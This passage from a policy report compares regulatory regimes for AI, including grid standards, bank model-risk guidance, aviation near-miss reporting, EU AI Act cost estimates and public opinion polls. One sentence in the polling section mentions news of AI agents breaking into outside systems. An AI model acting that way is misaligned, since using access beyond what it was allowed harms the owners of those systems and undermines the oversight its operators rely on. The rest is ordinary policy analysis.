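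This leaves at least one possible gap. Companies must record the approved configuration of important systems and check for changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a vendor's update can change an AI model's behaviour without altering anything in that record. The consultancy sells advice on such problems, but the warning is plausible for a model that runs on the vendor's servers. A standard could close the gap by requiring a new test whenever the model changes.

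NERC's newest proposals deal with AI mainly as a consumer of electricity. Large data centres can all switch to backup power at once, and the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the network. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write compulsory standards for these centres (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposal had passed its final industry ballot by mid-October and would cover computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent it to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Four months from order to proposal is fast compared with Europe's AI standards, which are late. NERC already had the staff, the voting procedure and a size threshold that anyone can check.

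### Model risk in American banks

Banks used statistical models to set credit limits and estimate losses long before machine learning was widely known. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing these models.

SR 11-7 asked a bank to keep an inventory of all its models, with their purposes and limits. Before the bank used a model, people who had not developed it and did not stand to gain from it were supposed to validate it by examining its assumptions, data and results. The bank then had to monitor the model and review it at least once a year. If a credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the reviewers have to find out whether the economy changed, the bank attracted different customers or the model was wrong from the start. They also need enough authority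 to make the bank fix the model or stop using it.

SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law just by departing from it. But supervisors examine large banks continually and can demand corrections. For much of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve could also block a large bank's plan to pay dividends if the bank's risk management was too weak. Most large banks therefore treated the guidance as close to compulsory.

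#### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 and loosened this arrangement considerably. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the basic practices of inventory, validation and monitoring. It no longer calls for a yearly review of every model, and it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

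The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a model that calculates a credit score from an applicant's income and debts, but not a language model that reads the whole application and recommends a decision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general risk management duties still apply to the excluded systems. But those duties give banks much less guidance on what to test.

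As of July, the regulators had not yet issued their planned request for public input on generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. Excluding generative and agentic AI from the guidance may keep regulators from applying old tests to a new technology, but it also means that guidance is least specific for the least familiar systems.

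#### Evidence from the SR 11-7 years

No study appears to have isolated the effect of SR 11-7, which applied to all large banks at once. The best-known failure came within a year of its publication. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new model to measure the risk of a trading portfolio in London, and the reported risk fell by about half. The bank's reviewers had validated the model in a hurry and missed a basic arithmetic error in a spreadsheet behind it. The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look half as volatile as they were. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades, though the bad model was only one of the causes.

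Evidence on bank supervision in general is more encouraging. In 2020 the economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest US banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that get less. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that guidance can work when examiners follow it up, but the study did not test model validation or fairness to borrowers. The 2026 revision weakens the follow-up for models.

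### Britain's debate about existing rules

British regulators have mostly argued that they do not need special rules for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers can be personally responsible for failures in their area. A lender that treats customers unfairly breaks the same rules whether a person or a model made the decision, and these rules will not go out of date when the technology changes.

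In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee disagreed with this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), which followed an inquiry begun almost a year earlier. More than 75% of British financial firms were already using AI, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm, a criticism also described in HFW's *AI in financial services*.

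The committee proposed fairly modest remedies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it wanted the FCA to explain before 2027 what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well senior managers must understand their firms' systems. It also wanted the regulators to run stress tests for market shocks that AI could cause.

The first request would keep the existing rules but clarify them. A manager responsible for a credit model needs to know whether reading a summary is enough or whether they must be able to explain individual refusals. The second request, for stress tests, addresses a risk that rules for individual firms can easily miss. If twenty banks use similar models and all sell the same assets on the same morning, each bank's own validation might still have found nothing wrong. The case for the stress tests seems stronger than the case for a separate AI law covering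 everything banks do.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

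The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong in a report to NASA. Analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then remove anything that could identify the sender and return the part of the form with the sender's name, stamped with the date. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Researchers and airlines can search the anonymous reports in a public database.

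The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it still imposes no penalty if the person reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no recent record of violations. The stamped slip proves that the person reported it in time. NASA has received more than two million reports.

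Aviation's reporting system is the strongest counterexample to the view that organisations reveal their failures only under compulsion. But it partly depends on compulsory rules, because a promise to waive a penalty is valuable only to someone who might otherwise face one. In the earlier calculation, a company weighed the fine for reporting a fault against the risk of larger fines for hiding it. Aviation removes the penalty for honest mistakes when people report them, so even a small risk of discovery makes reporting worthwhile. Pilots also have a motive that software vendors lack, because their own safety depends on the aircraft.

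Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after a death, a serious injury, substantial damage to the aircraft, or certain serious incidents such as a fire in flight. Treating accidents differently from near misses makes sense because accidents are rare and hard to hide, while near misses are common and often known only to the people involved.

Compulsory reporting can also work if people can report safely, as it did in Denmark. A law that took effect in 2001 required air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, so the rise doesn't show which mattered most, but a duty to report alone would probably not have overcome the fear of punishment.

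Voluntary reports, like workplace injury logs, can't show how often something happens, because their number also depends on how willing people are to report it. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, radar and cockpit warnings account for an unknown share of the improvement.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

These regimes had advantages that many uses of AI lack.

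| Setting | Organisations to inspect | Agreement on good practice | Inspectors | How visible is a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grid | More than a thousand | Strong, after decades of shared rules | Paid for by electricity users | Instruments record it within seconds |
| Large US banks | A few dozen | Fairly strong for conventional models | Permanent teams | Losses appear, sometimes after years |
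| US airlines | A few dozen large ones | Strong | Established regulator | Accidents are obvious, near misses less so |
| AI in public services | Many agencies of all sizes | Weak on fairness | Few with AI expertise | Claimants may never learn of it |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Hundreds or thousands | Strong on the physical limits, weaker on AI | Often already in place | Usually obvious once service fails |
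| AI in law enforcement | About 18,000 US police agencies | Growing for face matching | Rarely any outside the force | Hidden unless a suspect finds out |
| AI in finance | Many lenders, a few large ones | Strong on accuracy, weak on fairness | Already in place at banks | Wrong refusals are nearly invisible |

Having few firms to regulate helps but doesn't seem essential, since the grid regime covers more than a thousand. Paid inspectors matter more. In 2003, NERC had rules and audits but neither the money nor the authority to make companies comply. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness, because the department that enforces it has relied mainly on complaints.

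Existing regulation is easiest to extend to AI in critical infrastructure, because regulators there know the companies and can base standards on things everyone already measures, such as voltage or water pressure. Banking is the next easiest, although supervisors would have to look beyond banks' losses, from which they can learn little about borrowers who were wrongly refused loans.

Public services and policing have no established inspector for AI and no instrument that detects a wrong flag or match. Fines like those for the electricity grid would achieve little there until somebody paid to measure these errors, for example by regularly investigating a random sample of claims.

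Confidential reporting may be more useful in benefits offices, because caseworkers often see errors that nobody else does. A caseworker who notices that a fraud score keeps flagging people with two jobs could tell a neutral body, which could ask whether other offices had seen the same thing. Caseworkers usually fear their managers more than a regulator, so the law would have to protect them from their employers. Policing needs an exception to confidentiality. If an officer reports a false match that led to an arrest, the suspect and the court need to know, even if the officer is not punished for an honest mistake.

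## Estimates of what compliance costs

Many published cost figures for AI rules are based on one European study, and people who quote very different totals are often using the same numbers. The researchers finished the study in April 2021, before legislators had settled the text of the AI Act, so they had to guess what the final law would require.

### The cost per system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimates compliance costs for a hypothetical average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It splits each of five requirements into tasks, such as checking data or training staff, and estimates the hours for each task using standard tables from Germany's statistical office. It then multiplies the hours by an hourly wage of €32 and adds the cost of purchases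 and extra staff.

The estimate for human oversight is €7,764, made up of €864 for 27 hours of administrative work, €500 for software and €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time for a year.

| Requirement | Estimated yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
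| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Careful companies already do some of this work, so Renda and colleagues reduced the total by 36% for 2025, to €18,629. They assumed, without measuring existing practice, that the best-prepared industry, information technology, already did half the work and that other industries would partly catch up.

Several choices probably make the estimate too low. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling the rate would add almost €11,000 per system. Renda and colleagues also left out external lawyers and consultants. The oversight figure looks especially low for a benefits agency. The invented fraud score flagged 1,700 claims in its test, and at half an hour each, caseworkers would need 850 hours to review them, at a cost of €27,200. The agency might have paid for much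 of that work anyway, but the cost of oversight depends on the number of decisions people review as well as the number of systems.

The Commission used a much lower figure in its impact assessment. It assigned the cost of human oversight, €5,000 to €8,000 a year, to the deployer, and left out robustness and accuracy because companies that follow good practice already test for them. That left about €10,000 for the provider. After subtracting a third for work companies would do anyway, the Commission arrived at €6,000 to €7,000. But a mandate is meant to change the behaviour of vendors that don't test their systems, and they would have to pay for the tests as well. The Commission listed that cost separately from its main figure.

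### Certification and quality management

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of certification at €23,000, made up of €4,800 for 150 hours of preparing documents and €18,200 for roughly 50 hours of an outside assessor's time. If the product already needs an outside assessment for other reasons, the extra cost falls to €16,800. The final Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so these figures matter mainly for biometric systems.

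A quality management system costs far more. A company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take one product through assessment, then €71,400 a year, mostly for one employee's salary. A company that only had to upgrade its existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start. These figures come largely from interviews with one expert at Philips, who knew what it costs to comply with medical device rules. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought they were the most realistic estimates.

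A provider that assesses itself should pay less, because the estimate includes outside audits of the quality system and of a separate information-security system, and an outside review of the product. Without those audits and the review, the initial cost would be about €125,000 to €225,000 and the yearly cost €62,400.

The Commission excluded the cost of setting up a quality system from its main estimate. Its staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including the cost would be "misleading", according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a WIRED article that the American technology think tank ITIF excerpts on its website. This is more plausible for companies that make lifts or medical devices than for small firms that sell fraud scores.

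### One system or fifty

A company can use the same quality system for all its products. The table shows the cost per product for a company that starts without such a system, based on figures from Renda and colleagues.

| First-year cost per system | Company with one system | Company with fifty systems |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system | €180,000–292,550 | €3,600–5,851 |
| Documents and review for the product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
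| Upkeep of the quality system | €71,400 | €1,428 |
| Total | €264,400–401,450 | €18,028–44,779 |

The company with one system pays nine to fifteen times as much per system as the company with fifty. The real gap is probably smaller, because one employee could hardly keep fifty systems compliant. But even if the larger company needed ten employees for this, upkeep would cost only about €12,700 per system.

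Renda and colleagues estimate that compliance would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, roughly 80% of the cost for a company twice its size. Some of the businesses they interviewed said they might avoid regulated systems. Others suggested sharing testing facilities and legal advice.

The Commission argued in its impact assessment that large companies would gain little from their size, because most compliance costs recur with every new system. That is true of documents and testing but not of the quality system, which the Commission had left out.

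### The €31 billion dispute

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a July 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the proposed Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The Center, which is affiliated with ITIF, considered the estimate incomplete because it left out effects the Center could not quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe (ITIF, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*, 2021).

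CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, replied that Mueller had misused its figures. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS guessed that Mueller had multiplied its 17% figure by the highest forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The study's yearly figures support this guess, since they add up to €31.3 billion. But most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many companies already do part of the work.

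The estimates differ mainly because they assume different shares of high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues assumed 10%, and the Commission 5% to 15%. Mueller treated sectors making up about 35% of the economy as high-risk, though the Act regulates particular uses within a sector. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI examined 106 business AI systems and classed 18% as high-risk under the draft Act and another 40% as unclear.

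| Share of AI systems covered | Work companies already do | Cost in the EU, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ignored | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Subtracted | €24.2 billion |
| 58% (appliedAI, including unclear cases) | Subtracted | €14.0 billion |
| 35% (Mueller's share of sectors) | Subtracted | €8.5 billion |
| 18% (appliedAI, clear cases only) | Subtracted | €4.4 billion |
| 10% (Renda and colleagues) | Subtracted | €2.4 billion |

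Subtracting existing work reduces the total by less than a quarter, while assuming that 10% of systems are high-risk divides it by ten. Using the lower of the study's two market forecasts would reduce the €2.4 billion to about €1 billion.

CEPS was right that €31 billion was a gross exaggeration, but €2.4 billion is an incomplete total. Certifying every high-risk system would have added about €2 billion, and new quality systems would have added further costs.

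CEPS's objection to another of the Center's figures is weaker. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release by Mueller, put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that its numbers were different, but its own study gives €401,450 as the upper limit for the first year. The problem with the press release is the word "deploying", because the figure is for a provider with no quality system, and a firm that only uses someone else's AI doesn't need one.

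The two sides were also partly arguing about different documents. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, point out that the Center had not realized the study and the Commission's impact assessment were separate sources. *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, a later article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also confused the two by attributing the €400,000 to the EU's own impact assessment.

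Nobody can check these forecasts against events, because the high-risk duties did not apply in any of the five years.

### Savings from the 2026 amendments

When the Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, its officials estimated that the changes would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the calculation for each item.

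| Proposed change | Yearly saving | How officials calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among staff | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay the high-risk duties | €68–204 million | Compliance would cost 34% more without standards |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
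| Stop registering systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

The literacy item accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, but legislators didn't adopt that change as proposed. The literacy duty survives in a revised form, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the new version as less demanding. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that exempt systems must still register, though with less information. Without these two items, the estimate falls to between €74 million and €210 million, although companies may still save something on both.

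The estimate of the delay's saving assumes that costs would rise by 34% without standards. That figure comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary commitment to prepare for the Act. A fifth of those asked expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Officials did not publish their calculation, but the average comes to 34% if the first group is counted as 80%, the next two at their midpoints, and the companies that gave no figure as zero. Leaving out the companies that gave no figure would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

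The percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. Companies that wanted a delay had a reason to predict high costs. The Commission lists the saving as annual, although the delay lasts at most 16 months. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will face much the same extra cost then.

The mid-cap item contains a smaller discrepancy. Officials started with 38,000 companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it and that 10% of those developers are affected. These assumptions give about 520 affected companies rather than 1,250.

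Press reports made the savings sound more relevant to small firms than they were. Eunews (2025) reported at least €225 million a year from relief for small firms and small mid-caps, including simpler technical documentation. That amount matches the sum of the literacy and mid-cap items, and documentation accounts for only €2.5 million of it. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers changes to data and cybersecurity law.

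None of these figures measures net benefit. Officials acknowledged that the delay could postpone protection of fundamental rights. They judged this effect proportionate but did not quantify it.

### What organisations actually spend

There is little evidence of actual spending. In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents expected the literacy duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year, and 8% expected it to cost more than €100,000. Almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees.

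Banks would struggle to isolate the cost of AI compliance, because the same staff often validate models under financial rules. They welcomed the EU's delay, which suggests they expected a burden but doesn't show how large. US agencies' AI inventories show which practices an agency claims to have completed, but not how many staff hours they took. For small firms, Pellegrino's *The AI Act*, an article for a European alliance of small digital companies, called for a dedicated study of the Act's benefits and actual effects.

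Asking companies what they spend may not produce a reliable estimate. When the Commission asked about cookie banners, small firms reported yearly costs of €100 to €2,000, while one business association put the cost for a medium-sized publisher at €100,000 to €500,000. Officials used an average of €400. An authority could get better figures for AI by paying a random sample of providers to record the hours they spend on compliance in the first year the duties apply.

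### Effects of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the closest comparable broad digital mandate whose compliance costs have been measured. A 2013 study, cited by Renda and colleagues, predicted that it would cost the average small or medium-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 40% of such firms said they had spent more than €10,000 in the first year. The comparison is rough because the first year includes set-up costs, but it suggests that early estimates can be too low.

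In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States and found that those in the EU attracted fewer investments and less money soon after GDPR took effect.

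In another study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. This fits the fixed-cost problem, but most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018.

These costs are serious, but there is reason not to expect the same from AI mandates. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's strict duties cover a limited set of uses. A free phone app also has little in common with a fraud score that an agency buys through a long tender. The app study had no good comparison group because developers sell most apps worldwide. Changes in Google's own rules may therefore explain part of the fall. Some investment may have moved to the United States rather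 than disappeared. None of the three studies put a value on the privacy people gained, and some of the lost apps may have misused data.

The app study is most relevant to small vendors. The success of new products is hard to predict, so a rule that discourages many weak entrants may also discourage a few very good ones.

### Payments after failures

Compliance can look cheap compared with payments to victims. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, or at least €1.2 billion for 40,000 parents. In 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay Robodebt victims A$475 million on top of an earlier settlement. Detroit paid $300,000 for one wrongful arrest, more than ten times the estimated cost of certifying a system.

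If a mandate covered 10,000 public-sector systems at €29,277 each, it would cost about €293 million a year. To recover that through avoided compensation alone, it would have to prevent one payout as large as the Dutch one about every four years. At the Commission's figure of roughly €6,500 per system, preventing one every 18 years would be enough. Nobody knows whether a mandate would prevent payouts at either rate. The Dutch tax authority was already breaking privacy law, so it might have broken an AI mandate too.

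Compensation is also a poor measure of harm. It leaves out people who never learned that a system had misjudged them, and there is no agreed monetary value for a night in a cell or a year of wrongful debt collection. A credible benefit-cost ratio would need some value for these harms, an estimate of how many a mandate prevents, and records of what organisations spent. A randomised trial of impact assessments could supply the estimate and the spending records.

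## Surveys of public opinion and of voluntary compliance

Legislators have many opinion polls on AI regulation but no credible benefit-cost ratio for AI mandates. Most of the polls show large majorities for regulation. Surveys of organisations suggest that many support voluntary standards but far fewer put them into practice. Because both kinds of survey record what people say, they are good evidence of demand for rules but weaker evidence of what organisations do. They don't show whether a rule would prevent harms such as wrongful arrests or blackouts.

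### Support for regulation

The largest recent survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% believed that AI needs regulation (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*), and only 43% thought existing rules were adequate (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*).

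Majority support for AI regulation doesn't necessarily extend to the duties in laws like the AI Act, many of which concern discrimination. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 85% of people were at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity and 80% about job losses, but only 68% about bias or unfair treatment. Either bias or environmental damage ranked last among the concerns in every country. The researchers suggest that people may not know how AI can absorb bias from data. That seems plausible, since a rejected loan applicant rarely learns how the bank's model treats other people.

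In Britain, 72% of 3,513 people surveyed said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported a later poll in which 89% supported an independent regulator.

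The 72% figure gives some support to the Australian government's 2024 argument that low trust was holding back AI use, but respondents were only predicting how a law would make them feel. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 US adults, found that AI use had risen significantly over the past year while trust stayed low. Apparently people will use AI without trusting it, although they might use it more if they did.

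Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that 76% of 2,980 people in an American poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The poll took place in October 2026, before the November midterm elections. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults a similar question that June and July, 68% said "too little", 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". News between the two polls of AI agents breaking into outside systems may explain part of the difference, but so may the polls' samples and wording.

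Most of the Annenberg respondents had also answered in February and March. The share who said there was "too little" regulation had risen by less than three percentage points since then, which could be due to chance. But opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same period.

Majorities in both parties support regulation, but the majority is larger among Democrats. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Even among the heaviest AI users in the Annenberg survey, 63% wanted the government to do more.

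### How much the question matters

Almost everyone supports rules when the question mentions no drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 97% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% considered guardrails important. Support is lower when people can say that current regulation is about right or have to choose between regulation and something else they value. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. An undated poll by Public First, a research company, mentioned China and found more support for staying ahead than for developing AI responsibly.

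| What pollsters asked Americans | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI safety and security be subject to rules? | Vigers and Lall | 97% yes |
| Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Should government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible? | Vigers and Lall | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
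| Has government done too little to regulate AI, too much, or about the right amount? | Annenberg | 68% too little |
| Should the US government write the rules for private AI companies? | Vigers and Lall | 54% yes |
| Should the US put responsible development first, even if countries like China take the lead, or stay at the frontier? | Public First | 35% responsible development, 43% frontier |

The polls used different samples at different times, so wording doesn't account for the whole drop from 97% to 35%. But the mention of China probably matters a lot, because many people want both safety and leadership. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half held both views. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear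 how they would rank the two.

None of these questions includes a drawback that respondents would notice in their own lives. Slower AI development may sound like a problem for technology companies, or even an advantage to people who think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% of Americans held that view, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). A harder question would be whether people would wait three more weeks for a benefits decision, or pay slightly more for a loan, so that someone could test the software properly.

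Americans seem fairly clear that companies shouldn't test their own AI alone. In the 2025 Gallup survey, which let respondents choose more than one kind of tester, 72% supported testing by independent experts, 48% by government and 37% by the companies themselves. The EU lets providers assess their own credit-scoring and fraud-scoring systems, which looks out of line with these preferences, although Europeans might answer differently.

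### Police, banks and benefits agencies

The American questions above concern AI in general or the companies that develop it. Someone who wants OpenAI to meet safety standards may have no opinion about a bank's credit model. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. But the survey focused on advanced AI. Its most popular measure, a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, had 86% support but wouldn't help a claimant whom a simple fraud score had wrongly flagged.

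The British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), was more specific and covered eight uses of AI. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that the researchers asked about particular uses, in sectors such as policing, healthcare and finance, because attitudes vary between them. However, the 72% who wanted laws were answering a question about AI as a whole, so that figure does not measure support for a particular rule on face matching or credit scoring.

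Americans' expectations of AI also differ by use. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, but only 24% expected it to make government services more effective, and 31% expected it to make them less effective. Such doubts might lead people to support testing the AI used in benefits offices, or to oppose its use there altogether. The survey answers about government services don't show which.

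National majorities can also hide the views of the people most affected, since few respondents in an ordinary poll will have had a benefit stopped or been arrested after a facial recognition match. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes paid particular attention to groups that surveys often miss, including people on low incomes and Black and Asian people, which makes their approach more useful for these sectors than another national poll about AI guardrails.

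### Opinions and votes

Many voters favour stricter AI rules, but few seem to base their vote on them. In September 2026, 71% of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet when pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

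Voters acted more decisively on local projects. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. A data centre is visible and voters could reject it directly, whereas few will ever see an impact assessment. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in the same discussion that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI, but felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

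A legislator can therefore drop a duty such as Colorado's impact assessment with little risk of losing votes, even if most people support regulation in principle. The polls are better evidence that the public would accept a mandate than that it demands any particular one.

### Australia's voluntary standard

Australia has the most detailed survey evidence on voluntary compliance. Since 2021 the research firm Fifth Quadrant has measured how far organisations put responsible AI into practice, most recently with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. In 2024, 78% of businesses agreed with a set of statements about responsible AI, but only 29% had implemented the matching practices, according to Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024). Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) found that organisations had adopted an average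 of 12 of 38 practices.

Fifth Quadrant aligned its 2025 questions with the new Voluntary AI Safety Standard and surveyed 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations (*Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary*, 2025). Its *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) reported that only 23% had fully implemented human oversight and that many overestimated their capabilities. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share with full human oversight could be anywhere from about 19% to 27%.

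The same release reports a 4% rise in organisations at the "leading" stage. This is weak evidence that the voluntary standard changed anyone's behaviour, because the index had also changed and now covered 45 practices, according to HCAMag's *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations later completed an online version. These organisations chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in responsible AI than most.

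Surveys like these may still overstate compliance, because the people responsible for AI are reporting on their own work. Staff at the US tax agency said they had done the checks that inspectors found no record of, so a questionnaire would probably have counted the agency's systems as tested. Workers' own accounts also raise doubts about oversight. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, according to The New Times. An employer with a good policy on human oversight could be unaware of either problem.

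### Promises to the White House

Outsiders can look for evidence of compliance themselves instead of relying on self-assessments. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into a detailed scoring scheme in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. The average was 52% in the online abstract and 54% in the published paper.

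A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it would lose points, so these scores don't mean that companies broke half their promises. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the score may understate their actual security. It does show that the public had little means of checking that promise.

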